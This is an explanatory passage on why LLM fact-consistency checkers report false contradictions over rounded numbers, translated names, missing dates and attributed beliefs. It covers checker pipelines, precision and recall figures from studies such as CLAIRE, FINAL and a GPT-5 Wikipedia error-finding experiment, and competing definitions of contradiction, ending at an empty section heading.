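# False alarms in LLM fact-consistency checking: rounding, translated names, missing dates and reported beliefs

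## How a fact-consistency checker works and what a false alarm is

A fact-consistency checker uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to judge whether a statement (the claim) agrees with other text (the evidence). The system retrieves the evidence, which can be passages, tables or records. Editors run these checkers on encyclopedias, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other models. Checkers find real errors, but they also report contradictions where a careful reader would see none. Such a report is called a false alarm, or false positive.

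In October 2025, Tilman Bayer, a long-standing Wikipedia editor, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to find at least one error in Wikipedia's article on the archaeologist Georg Karo. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reproduces the reply. The article listed a German decoration, the "Knight Commander's Cross". ChatGPT reported this wording as a mistake, citing an official notice of July 1952 that calls the award *Großes Verdienstkreuz mit Stern*, which it translated as "Grand Cross of Merit with Star". But "Knight Commander's Cross" is the German federal government's own English name for the award, so the article and the notice are both correct and the report was a false alarm. The same reply also caught a real mistake, an excavation credited to the wrong archaeologist.

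A claim contradicts the evidence when the two cannot both be true of the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense. A difference between them is acceptable if both can be true. A checker raises a false alarm when it reports a contradiction where there is only an acceptable difference or no difference at all.

### From text to verdict

Most checkers first split a text into atomic facts, which are short, self-contained statements that each carry one piece of information. They do this because a sentence can be partly right and partly wrong. The practice goes back to *FActScore* (2023), which scores a text by the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. An LLM usually does the splitting. In *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, it is prompted for "short statements that each contain one piece of information". Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective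 Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, call the whole approach "decompose-then-verify".

The pieces being checked are small. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 89,300 atomic facts from 10,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 320 characters each. That is about nine facts from a few sentences at most, and each fact has to make sense without the others.

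Next the checker looks for evidence. A search engine can rank passages by the words they share with the claim, by how close they are in meaning (computed from numerical representations of the text), or by both, and another model often reorders the results. Only a few passages reach the model that judges the claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, capped the evidence at eight passages and 16,000 characters in total. When the evidence is statistical, the checker can query a database instead. Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, had an LLM write queries against 434 tables from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that publishes economic and social statistics. The tables averaged almost 600,000 rows.

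The checker then compares the claim with a passage, a task researchers call natural language inference (NLI). The three standard verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Take the claim "The capital of Thailand is Bangkok". A passage naming Bangkok as the capital supports it, and one naming Phuket refutes it. A passage about Thai rainfall doesn't give enough information, because it doesn't show whether the claim is true or false.

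Some checkers have only two labels, such as "supported" and "not supported", and use the second both for claims that the evidence refutes and for claims that it doesn't address. Anyone who reads "not supported" as "contradicted" will count gaps in the search results as errors in the text. Even with three labels, models differ in how they apply them. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared three open models on scientific claims. Qwen3 found 80% of the 152 contradicted claims, Llama 3.1 found 39% and Mistral 27%. But Qwen3 also answered "Not Enough Evidence" for a third of the 858 supported claims.

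A checker can also return a score. CLAIRE, the system that Semnani and colleagues built to find statements in Wikipedia that contradict each other, scores each claim from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent). In the worked examples in its prompt, the Phuket passage scores 0.8 to 0.9. A passage that gives the capital as Krung Thep Maha Nakhon, the Thai name of Bangkok, scores 0.2 to 0.4, or 0 if the model also receives a note that the two names mean the same city. Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the system flags a claim. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker flags only the Phuket passage, but with 0.3 it may flag both.

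If the original text held several facts, the system has to combine their verdicts. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) treats the whole claim as false if any atomic claim in it is false. This rule is logically sensible, but it makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a passage holds nine true facts and the checker wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The probability that the whole passage is wrongly marked false is then 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Under a *FActScore*-style average, one false alarm would lower the same passage's score by a ninth.

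Programmed rules may also change the model's verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The checker retrieved the sentence that refutes this, and the model reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because that verdict had no supporting passage, a validation rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

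### Who receives the verdict

When a checker is used to find errors in reference works, an editor reads its output. Semnani and colleagues put CLAIRE into a browser extension that highlights doubtful sentences on Wikipedia pages and shows the conflicting passages beside them. Editors liked the links to evidence. But they also had to look into false alarms, and one reported feeling "very annoyed every time it was wrong".

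Professional fact-checkers are more demanding, and a verdict alone is of little use to them. According to Eldifrawi and colleagues, they want original sources rather than news reports about those sources, and a date on every piece of evidence.

Much of the output never reaches a person. When developers grade a model's answers, a second model compares each answer with a reference answer and a program adds up the results. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 test questions from Google, show how this goes wrong. One question asks how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer was 2,111,578, a model answered 2,111,532, and the older grading prompt marked the answer incorrect over 46 visitors in two million. With an accepted range written into the reference answer, the grader marked it correct. (Two exact counts of the same visitors cannot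 both be right, so this pass rests on a tolerance, the size of numerical difference that the designers tell a checker to accept.)

Developers also check summaries against their source documents, and answers against the search results used to write them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes a manual review of 100 false positives per model from such checks. One cause was that the checking model missed a deduction and flagged a fact that followed directly from the source.

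False alarms have different consequences when a checker's verdicts are used in training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the same checking pipeline to build training data and to evaluate the finished models. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, note that checkers also serve as reward models, programs whose scores guide a model's training. In that role, a false alarm penalises the model for a true sentence, with no editor to overrule the verdict.

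### Counting false alarms

Four counts describe how a checker performs once it has a threshold. The counts below are for CLAIRE on 478 hand-labelled Wikipedia facts. They were calculated from the accuracy and F1 that Semnani and colleagues published, so they may be off by one or two.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real contradiction | 168 | 28 (missed) |
| No contradiction | 119 (false alarms) | 163 |

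Precision is the share of flags that mark real contradictions, here 168 out of 287, or 59%. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the checker flags, here 168 out of 196, or 86%. An editor working through these flags would waste about two checks in every five. Precision also depends on how common real contradictions are in the material. When they are rare, most flags fall on harmless claims, even if the checker treats each claim the same way.

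F1 combines the two figures into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 59% precision and 86% recall, F1 is about 70%. A large gap between precision and recall lowers F1, so a checker with 10% precision and 100% recall gets an F1 of 18%, where a plain average would give 55%. F1 doesn't show whether a checker's errors are mostly false alarms or missed contradictions. A checker with 86% precision and 59% recall would have the same F1, but it would raise far fewer false alarms and miss far more contradictions. Seo and colleagues report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

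All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Raising it usually means fewer false alarms and more misses. Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge the scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of real contradictions that the checker flags against the share of harmless claims that it flags, as the threshold varies across its full range. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real contradiction scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless claim, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. CLAIRE's 75.1% on these facts means that it ranked about one in four such pairs wrongly.

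Adjusting the threshold helps only if the scores are spread out. When Semnani and colleagues ran their systems on OpenAI's o3-mini, the model rarely gave a score between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving the threshold within that range would change few verdicts.

### Four harmless differences, and where they enter

Looking through CLAIRE's mistakes, Semnani and colleagues grouped a set of them in 2025 as "context-dependent false positives". The system had noticed a genuine discrepancy and missed the context that made it acceptable. Four kinds recur:

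- A number is rounded or less precise, as when a claim has a population of 4.8 million and the evidence has 5 million.
- A name appears in another language or translation, as with the Japanese album "DoriMusu 1", in English "Dreams 1".
- A fact comes from a different date, as when an undated population figure for France meets a figure for some earlier year.
- A belief, report or intention belongs to one person and not another: "Alice believes Earth is flat" is compatible with "Bob believes Earth is round".

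Their list also has disagreement among scholars, which is close kin to Alice and Bob.

It is important to know which step of the pipeline caused an error, because a repair at another step may do nothing. In one experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, with small evidence stores that made searching easy, the checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. The model already had the complete evidence for 33 of them, so a better search engine would have fixed at most one. These were missed verdicts, not false alarms, but the same reasoning applies to false alarms.

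Extraction tends to drop dates and attributions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The phrase "as of 2026" is a temporal qualifier, which specifies when the statement holds. An extractor that splits the sentence into the smallest possible facts produces "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the year and the exclusion into separate facts. The population figure alone then conflicts with counts from other years and with counts that include the overseas departments.

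Extracting a claim can also remove the topic of a reported opinion, or even the speaker. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations, and the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or health care and call the claim false, although nothing it found contradicts the original sentence. The extraction prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI summaries above Google's search results, guards against losing the speaker. If the text has someone saying that a law would take effect in July 2026, the extracted claim must include who said it. Otherwise the claim would be about the law itself, and a later change to the timetable would seem to refute it.

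Retrieval can return evidence about the wrong subject, or about the right subject at the wrong time. One claim in the Wikipedia test data is that Jonathan Browning was born in 1859. The claim is about the son of a gunsmith with the same name, but a search turns up the father, born in 1805, whose birth date seems to contradict it. Semnani and colleagues found that every system they tested frequently confused namesakes in this way. This differs from the case of the translated album title, where one thing has two names. A system can also make a mistake before the comparison starts, when it has to work out whom a description refers to. In an example from *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025), a checker looking for the actress who made her drama debut in *Friday Night Lights* chose Connie Britton instead of Amber Heard, and used the wrong person in the rest of its search.

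Rounded numbers and translated names mostly cause errors at the comparison step, when the model reads too literally. Devasier and colleagues asked two LLMs, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, to check generated claims against the data behind them. Llama 3.3 tended to answer "False" if a claim involved any rounding, so they rewrote the prompt to allow minor differences. Rounding also caused most of the "False" verdicts they examined from Qwen3, although they had deliberately allowed it to make the claims sound natural. Literal reading can also lead a model to abstain instead of flagging a claim. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which tests what LLMs know, found that its judging model sometimes accepted that a fact was present only if it was restated almost word for word.

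People write some of this literalness into the checker's instructions. CLAIRE's prompt includes a worked example in which a Korean song is titled "Song is Universal" in the claim and "Universal Song" in the evidence. According to the explanation, the two titles probably refer to the same song, but the example still assigns an inconsistency score of about 0.8, well above the 0.5 at which the system raises a flag.

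## How often checkers raise false alarms, and of what kinds

In three studies from 2025, roughly a third to a half of the errors that LLM checkers reported were false alarms. Some narrower checkers have since done much better, and some loosely instructed ones much worse. None of the three studies gives separate counts for rounding, translated names, missing dates and reported beliefs, but each gives some information about what went wrong.

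### Checking one fact against all of Wikipedia

CLAIRE has a harder task than an ordinary fact-checker, which can stop at the first passage that clearly supports or refutes a claim. CLAIRE looks for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. Semnani and colleagues call a fact inconsistent if any other information in the encyclopedia refutes it, so one supporting passage is not enough to show that a fact is consistent. For example, one claim in the study is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

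This definition makes false alarms more likely, because a single wrong "refuted" verdict is enough to flag a fact. Suppose a model wrongly answers "refuted" for 1% of harmless passages, and its errors are independent. A fact checked against 20 harmless passages, one at a time, then has an 18% chance of a false alarm.

CLAIRE is an agent, so the model chooses what to do at each step. It can take up to ten steps, and each search returns 15 passages. Besides searching, it can look up people or things that share a name and summarise how they differ, or request background on an unfamiliar subject, such as tie-break rules in tennis. Semnani and colleagues compared it with two simpler systems. "Retrieve-and-verify" finds 20 passages and gives them all at once to the model, which returns a score. The "NLI pipeline" compares the fact with each passage separately and counts the refutations.

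To test all three, they built a dataset called WikiCollide. Contradictions are rare in ordinary text, so they ran a simple checker, based on the small model GPT-4o mini, over the 89,300 facts they had extracted. It flagged 1,880. Human annotators first compared each flagged fact with its source paragraph and threw out almost half because the extraction step had distorted them, which left 955. That makes sense, since a distorted fact is more likely than a faithful one to contradict the rest of Wikipedia.

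Some of the researchers and 17 crowdworkers with graduate degrees annotated the 955 facts, spending an average of 6.5 minutes on each. They found 331 inconsistent and 624 consistent. So 18% of the simple checker's 1,880 flags led to a confirmed contradiction.

Numbers account for 54.7% of the confirmed contradictions. Another 17.5% are logical conflicts, such as a plain negation, 10.6% come from differing definitions, 7.9% concern dates or the order of events, and 6.0% concern who or what something is. The remaining few involve categories and places. Many of the real contradictions look minor. In 23.0% of all cases, the two figures differ by one unit. For example, one article dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC, while another dates it to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th. A checker that ignored every difference of one unit would miss nearly a quarter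 of the real contradictions in this dataset.

The labels have two weaknesses. Annotators couldn't read all of Wikipedia to confirm that nothing contradicted a fact. They read an average of 21 passages for each fact they labelled consistent, so some of CLAIRE's apparent false alarms may be contradictions they missed. They also saw CLAIRE's findings and GPT-4o's arguments for both verdicts while labelling, which may have biased them towards CLAIRE's answers.

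The table shows the results on the 478 test facts, with GPT-4o as the model in every system. The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and F1.

| System | AUROC | F1 | Contradictions found (of 196) | False alarms (of 282 consistent facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 75.1% | 69.6% | 168 | 119 |
| Retrieve-and-verify | 73.0% | 69.7% | 170 | 122 |
| NLI pipeline | 72.2% | 70.2% | 186 | 148 |

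The NLI pipeline has the highest F1 but also raises the most false alarms. It flagged more than half of the consistent facts, which is unsurprising, since it needs only one refuting passage to flag a fact. CLAIRE ranks facts best, but a two-point lead in a single run on 478 facts is weak evidence that the agent is better. At the thresholds used here, it raised only about three fewer false alarms than retrieve-and-verify, despite its extra searching.

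Semnani and colleagues also ran CLAIRE with o3-mini and Llama 3.1 on the other 477 facts, their validation set. With GPT-4o it found about 116 of the 135 contradictions there and raised 93 false alarms. With o3-mini it raised only 46 false alarms, but found only 68 contradictions. The two versions had almost the same accuracy, 76.5% and 76.3%, so accuracy is a poor guide to how many false alarms a checker raises. Llama 3.1 did worse than o3-mini on both counts, with 58 contradictions found and 71 false alarms. All three models are now old, and these figures don't measure how current models perform.

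WikiCollide also exaggerates how often a checker goes wrong on ordinary text. Bayer (2025), reviewing the study in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, points out that the dataset favours facts likely to be inconsistent and doesn't represent Wikipedia as a whole. The selection also affects the consistent facts. Each had already caused a false alarm in the simple checker, so a model is unusually likely to flag them wrongly.

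A separate audit gives a better idea of normal use. Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia, and it flagged 44. On manual review, 23 were real contradictions and 21 were false alarms, a precision of about 52%. This figure is rough because there were so few flags, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 66%.

The 21 false alarms amount to 3% of the facts without a confirmed contradiction, compared with 42% of the consistent facts in the WikiCollide test set. Precision is still no higher in the random sample, because real contradictions are also much rarer there. From the 23 confirmed cases, the researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts, or between 38 and 122 million, contradict another fact. If CLAIRE performed as it did in the audit across the whole encyclopedia, it would raise a similar number of false alarms.

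### Checking summaries against their sources

A checker that searches a whole encyclopedia has many chances to pick up the wrong evidence. FINAL, the test set introduced in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, avoids this problem by giving the model only one text and a summary of it. The model has to list everything in the summary that the text doesn't support, which is a stricter standard than contradiction. If the summary gives someone's first name and the text doesn't, that counts as an error even when the name is right. A false alarm in FINAL therefore occurs when the model flags something that the text does support.

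FINAL has 1,405 pairs of texts and summaries, with 2,131 known errors. The pairs come from an older dataset, DeFacto, whose annotators had marked 500 of the selected summaries as free of errors. The researchers asked GPT-4o to list as many suspected errors as it could, then checked its suggestions by hand. They found errors in 128 of the 500 "clean" summaries. Under the old labels, a model that reported these errors would have been penalised for false alarms. The researchers also dropped 181 examples they couldn't decide on. In one, the summary called an accident "serious", but the text said only that the injured people needed hospital treatment.

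They tested four models, first with a plain prompt and then with one that told the model to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Plain prompt: precision / recall | Step-by-step prompt: precision / recall | F1, plain → step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% / 35% | 68% / 51% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% / 26% | 66% / 67% | 0.40 → 0.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% / 49% | 62% / 54% | 0.48 → 0.57 |
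| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% / 53% | 59% / 54% | 0.51 → 0.56 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1, 0.67. Reasoning raised F1 for every model, but it didn't always reduce false alarms. Claude reported many more errors when it reasoned, and a larger share of its reports were wrong. Gemini and Llama improved mainly in precision. Even with reasoning, 32% to 41% of reported errors were not real.

Those percentages are probably a little too high. GPT-4o graded the reports by matching each reported error to the list of known ones, and it found 92% of the matches that human graders found. When a model reported the same error twice, the second report also counted against its precision.

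Splitting the job into two steps reduced false alarms. The model first decided whether a summary contained any error, and listed individual errors only if the answer was yes. Precision rose to 76% for all four models, but recall fell to between 38% and 51% because the first step wrongly passed too many summaries that had errors.

In another test, the researchers used only summaries with errors. In one version of the prompt, they told the models that there were errors and removed the option to answer "None". Average precision fell from 72% to 67% while recall rose by only about one point, so this change is a poor choice for a checker's prompt. Claude's results didn't change, and the whole loss came from the other three models.

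### Asking for at least one error

Bayer's experiment with GPT-5 used such a prompt: "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page". Every day from 6 October to 5 November 2025, Bayer gave the prompt and a link to that day's featured article to ChatGPT's "Extended Thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers. Featured articles have Wikipedia's highest quality rating and have passed a review for accuracy. Bayer then checked each alleged error, often after reading up on the subject.

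ChatGPT found at least one real error in 28 of the 31 articles, or 90%. The published table has verdicts on 56 alleged errors. Bayer corrected 35 of them and agreed with three more without changing the article, which makes 38 confirmed errors, or 68%. Another 13 allegations were wrong, four were inconclusive, and one didn't apply because it depended on a reading of the article that Wikipedia's guidelines rule out.

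The prompt left no room for the answer that an article was fine, but the order of the claims suggests that this explains only some of the wrong reports. ChatGPT often reported the one error requested and then offered others as optional extras. The first claim about each article was valid in 24 of 31 cases (77%), and the later ones in 14 of 25 (56%). Nine of the 13 wrong reports were later claims, which the prompt hadn't required. An editor who read only the first claim each day would have avoided those nine but missed 14 valid corrections.

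The totals also depend on what one person considered an error. The article on the British fourpence said that it and the silver threepence had the same diameter and "could not co-exist". ChatGPT objected that both coins had circulated for about ten years. Bayer accepted the objection but called it a bit nitpicky. In the comments, an editor named Wehwalt disagreed, comparing the phrase to saying that two people cannot live under the same roof. He also complained that Bayer's correction had added a doubt that wasn't in the source. If Wehwalt is right, the share of articles with a valid error drops from 90% to 87%. The experiment has no figure for recall because nobody knows how many errors ChatGPT missed.

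### Results from 2026

Newer models can do considerably better. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how language models handle conflicting evidence, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge whether documents support or contradict a claim. The model's overall accuracy was above 90% both for cases with a conflict and for cases without one, so it misjudged fewer than one in ten of the latter.

A specialised checker can have an even lower false-alarm rate. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a model trained to compare X-ray reports with evidence from the images. The model caught 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and wrongly flagged only 0.6% of 262 consistent ones. But its task was much easier than CLAIRE's, because it received the relevant evidence instead of having to search for it and had to recognise only three kinds of problem.

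Newer general-purpose models don't necessarily raise fewer false alarms. *Solver to System* (2026) tested several generations of Qwen models, all of roughly similar size, on comparing four versions of the same scientific simulation: a description, the mathematics, the code and the resulting trajectories. The newer models were better at identifying which version was wrong once they had detected a real disagreement. But when all four versions agreed, they reported a disagreement at a high rate, with no improvement over the older models.

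The prompt also affects how many false alarms a checker raises. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared two prompts for finding contradictions in companies' privacy policies. With the looser prompt, 17.1% of the contradictions reported by Gemini were real, as were 9.1% of those reported by a GPT model. A prompt with explicit criteria for what counts as a contradiction raised these figures to 25.0% and 26.3%, so about three in four reports were still wrong. For example, the stricter prompt prevented a false alarm about WhatsApp, whose policy names an Irish company as the service provider for EU users and tells users to send privacy questions to a company in the United States, which can both be true.

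A stricter prompt can also cause more false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a cited legal source supports the point a lawyer makes. A prompt that directed the model to the cited page helped it catch more bad citations, but also raised the share of good citations it rejected by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. Designers sometimes accept this trade-off deliberately. In *CLASH* (2026), a first pass with GPT-5 mini had a precision of only 9% to 36% because it was designed to miss as little as possible before a second check.

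How a system combines its evidence can matter more than which model it uses. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that check whether a paper's references are genuine. LLM agents that could make five database lookups caught 97% to 99% of the bad references but also flagged 43% to 48% of the good ones. A conventional program with fixed rules caught 82% and wrongly flagged 5%. The agents' setup treated a reference as suspect if any one database had no match, so even a failed connection could cause a false alarm. In a simplified rerun on three databases, flagging a reference only when all three lacked it cut false alarms from 73% to 5%.

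That rule wouldn't work unchanged for CLAIRE. If one Wikipedia table has the wrong date for a title and ten articles have the right one, they still contradict each other, and a checker that flagged contradictions only when the passages agreed would miss this one.

Not all models lean towards false alarms. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 mostly erred on scientific claims by answering "Not Enough Evidence", though that answer was often correct. A separate NLI model, given the same sentences, disagreed with each LLM on more than 60% of claims, usually by giving a definite verdict where the LLM abstained. When they disagreed, the LLM was right about three times in four.

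### What causes the false alarms

Semnani and colleagues don't say how many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from rounding, translated names, dates, differing viewpoints, scholarly disagreement or confused namesakes. Their error analysis therefore can't show which of these problems is most worth fixing.

FINAL comes closer to a count. Its creators read 100 false positives from each of the four models and sorted them into five kinds. They illustrate the kinds with a text about a Japanese spacecraft that collected samples from an asteroid. The text later mentions "the Hayabusa2 probe", and the summary has "Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft".

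| Kind | What the model reported | Why the report was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The text doesn't say that the samples returned to Earth | It does say so |
| Missed deduction | The text doesn't say that Hayabusa2 is Japanese | The Japanese spacecraft and the Hayabusa2 probe are the same craft |
| Omission | The summary doesn't mention that the mission was a major achievement | A summary can leave things out and still be true |
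| Overly literal | The summary has "spacecraft" where the text has "probe" | Both words fit |
| Invented | The summary implies that the landing was recent | "Has returned" doesn't say when |

Missed deductions and omissions were the most common kinds of false alarm. The omissions are surprising, because the prompt told the models to check only what was in the summary. The "overly literal" category, the closest match to complaints about rounded numbers or translated names, was less common. But FINAL is a poor test of such complaints. Each summary is based on a single text, so the same name is unlikely to appear in two languages, or the same statistic from two different years. The categories can also overlap. A model that fails to recognize that "DoriMusu 1" and "Dreams 1" are the same album has both read too literally and missed a deduction.

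In Bayer's experiment, four or perhaps five of the 13 wrong reports seem to have come from misread page markup, making it the largest single cause, rather than from faulty reasoning about facts. Wikipedia builds parts of its pages from templates, and some of their output apparently never reached the model. In the article on the African striped weasel, for instance, ChatGPT reported that the translations of two Latin words were missing, although they appear on the page. A better model or prompt may not help if the input is missing some of the text.

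Three more of the 13 involved differences in names or dates that a careful reader could accept: the translated name of the German decoration, variant spellings of plant names, and which year to give for a scientific discovery. The other five varied. In one, ChatGPT said that a cited news article didn't support the sales figure for the game *Terraria*, but the article, which was mainly about another game, did contain the figure. In another, it measured the distance from an archaeological site to the sea from the wrong point on the coast.

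*ConflictScore* reports a different mix of errors in a manual review of 50 that remained, which included both missed conflicts and false alarms. Eleven arose because a document was internally inconsistent, six came from faulty inference, and five came from confusion about which person or thing a passage meant.

Rounding was the main problem in only one of these sets of results, the statistical claims that Devasier and colleagues gave to Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. For 16% of the claims, at least one of the two models did not accept the claim as true. Rounding caused most of Qwen3's "False" verdicts. Almost any claim about statistical tables contains a number, so this harmless difference came up often.

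## Deciding which differences count as contradictions

Devasier and colleagues could call Qwen3's "False" verdicts false alarms because they had already decided that rounding was acceptable. If they had required exact figures, the same verdicts would have been correct. A team can't tell whether a flag is a false alarm without such a standard, so it needs to write one down before choosing a model or drafting a prompt.

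A team without a clear standard can end up applying two conflicting ones. CLAIRE's prompt teaches the model to flag the two translations of the Korean song title, but Semnani and colleagues count such flags as mistakes in their error analysis. A model that follows the prompt more closely may therefore raise more false alarms.

### Three definitions

Under the strictest definition, two statements contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. The annotation guidelines in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) use this definition, with the example "Mary is on a vacation in Florida" and "Mary is at the office, working". But even these sentences can both be true if they describe two Marys or different weeks. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) gives a similar pair, "An ogre snores" and "An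 ogre does not snore", which can both be true if there are two ogres. Annotators of a well-known set of sentence pairs labelled many such pairs as contradictions because they assumed that both sentences were about the same individual.

Taken literally, the strict definition finds very few contradictions in ordinary writing, which rarely specifies every person and date. In 2008 Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning proposed a looser definition, under which two texts are contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be considered true simultaneously" (*Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*). De Marneffe's dissertation, *What's That Supposed to Mean?*, illustrates this with two articles about a factory. One reports that 100 people were working inside the plant where police defused some rockets, and the other reports that 100 people were injured there.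 Both could logically be true, but most readers would conclude that one article is wrong. De Marneffe argues that the looser definition fits people's intuitions better than the logical one. In *Contradictoriness*, Feinmann (2023) similarly concludes that the textbook notion of a contradiction, a sentence false in every possible world, does little to explain which single sentences feel contradictory.

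Applying the looser definition requires some knowledge of the world. De Marneffe and colleagues compare two reports from Iraq. One says a bombing killed five soldiers on a Friday, and the other says gunmen killed three on a Saturday. Such attacks were frequent, so the reports probably describe different events. But if one text says Princess Diana died in Paris and another says the fatal car accident was in London, they must conflict, because the accident happened only once.

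Some training data skips this step. The annotators of SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for NLI, assumed that both sentences in a pair described the same scene, so they labelled "A man is driving down a lonely road" as contradicting a sentence about a black race car starting up in front of a crowd. *PropSegmEnt* (2022) uses this pair to argue for a narrower definition of contradiction when nobody knows whether two texts refer to the same thing. A fact checker usually doesn't know this, because its evidence comes from a search.

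*CLASH*, which looks for conflicts between an organisation's policies, counts two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both. A leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff don't conflict, because they never apply to the same employee.

The definitions differ, for example, when one clause gives supervisors the final decision on leave requests and another gives it to the human resources office.

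| Definition | Nobody knows whom the clauses cover | One covers faculty, the other temporary staff | Both cover all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: cannot both be true | No contradiction | No contradiction | Contradiction |
| Looser: very unlikely to both be true | Contradiction | No contradiction | Contradiction |
| Scope-based | Undecided | No contradiction | Contradiction |

The definitions disagree only when the context is missing, but it often is when a checker works on extracted facts. The scope-based definition is the most useful of the three here because it shows what the checker needs to look up.

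However, this definition excludes some cases that *CLASH* counts as contradictions. *CLASH* counts different deadlines for the same form as a contradiction, yet an employee who meets the earlier deadline satisfies both. It also treats a ban on scheduling leave in the final two weeks of a job as contradicting permission to do so, although someone who takes no leave complies with both clauses. To cover these examples, a team would have to add that two rules also conflict if they set different terms for the same thing, or if one allows what the other forbids.

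For factual claims, having the same scope means being about the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense.

### The standard depends on the purpose

Whether a difference matters depends on the task. For example, the two counts of visitors to Edinburgh Castle differ by 46 in about 2.1 million. Someone grading a model's answers can accept either count, but an encyclopedia editor who finds both in different articles has probably found a mistake, though the editor might decide to fix it later.

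An auditor has the least room to be lenient. If the two numbers were totals in euros from a ledger and from the invoices behind it, the gap of 46 euros would need an explanation, because it could come from one small error or from several large ones that almost cancel out. But the auditor could accept "about 2.1 million euros" in the introduction to an annual report, because "about" shows that the figure is approximate.

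How to treat conflicting reports also depends on the purpose of the check. De Marneffe and colleagues wrote for information analysts, who need to know when sources disagree, whether because of politics or disinformation. One of their examples concerns Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005. In one text, a police statement reinforces reports that eyewitnesses saw him jump over a ticket barrier in a padded jacket. In the other, leaked documents suggest that he walked in casually wearing a light denim jacket. An analyst would want this conflict flagged, but for an encyclopedia editor the flag would be a false alarm if the article correctly attributes each account to its source.

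They also count a rising death toll as conflicting information. They present two reports of an explosion in Qana, one with "more than 50" civilians killed and the other with 78 confirmed dead. Strictly, the two are compatible because 78 is more than 50, and their own software treats "over 100" and 200 as a match. An analyst following the event may still want to see both figures, but a checker would be wrong to report them as an error.

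### Strict and lenient standards

The best argument for a strict standard is that small differences are often real errors, like the one-unit discrepancies in WikiCollide. A generous tolerance can also hide larger mistakes. Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa was born in February 1902, so he was at least 33. A checker that ignored differences of up to five years would have missed this. If a strict checker reports too much, someone can filter its output later, but they can't recover errors that a lenient checker never reported.

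The case for leniency is that people have limited time and stop trusting a tool that is often wrong. One editor who tried CLAIRE's browser extension was impressed to see 126 possible inconsistencies within a few minutes. Checking them all would take almost 14 hours at 6.5 minutes each, the average time that WikiCollide's annotators needed. Another editor found that the tool treated Palladian architecture as incompatible with styles such as Georgian, and so flagged American buildings that Wikipedia listed as showing Palladian influence. A single wrong assumption about two categories can produce many false alarms. De Marneffe and colleagues made their system cautious because they expected real contradictions to be rare in practice and didn't want to bury them under false alarms.

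A tool can be useful despite false alarms. In the same user study, eight experienced editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots and any other tools they liked. But the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. On an ordinary page, editors would find fewer real errors by checking the flags.

A team can settle part of this dispute by deciding separately whether a difference is a contradiction and whether it is worth spending time on. A date that is wrong by one year is still wrong, even if it is the lowest priority. A team that changes its definition of a contradiction every time reviewers complain can no longer compare this month's false alarms with last month's.

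### People disagree about the labels

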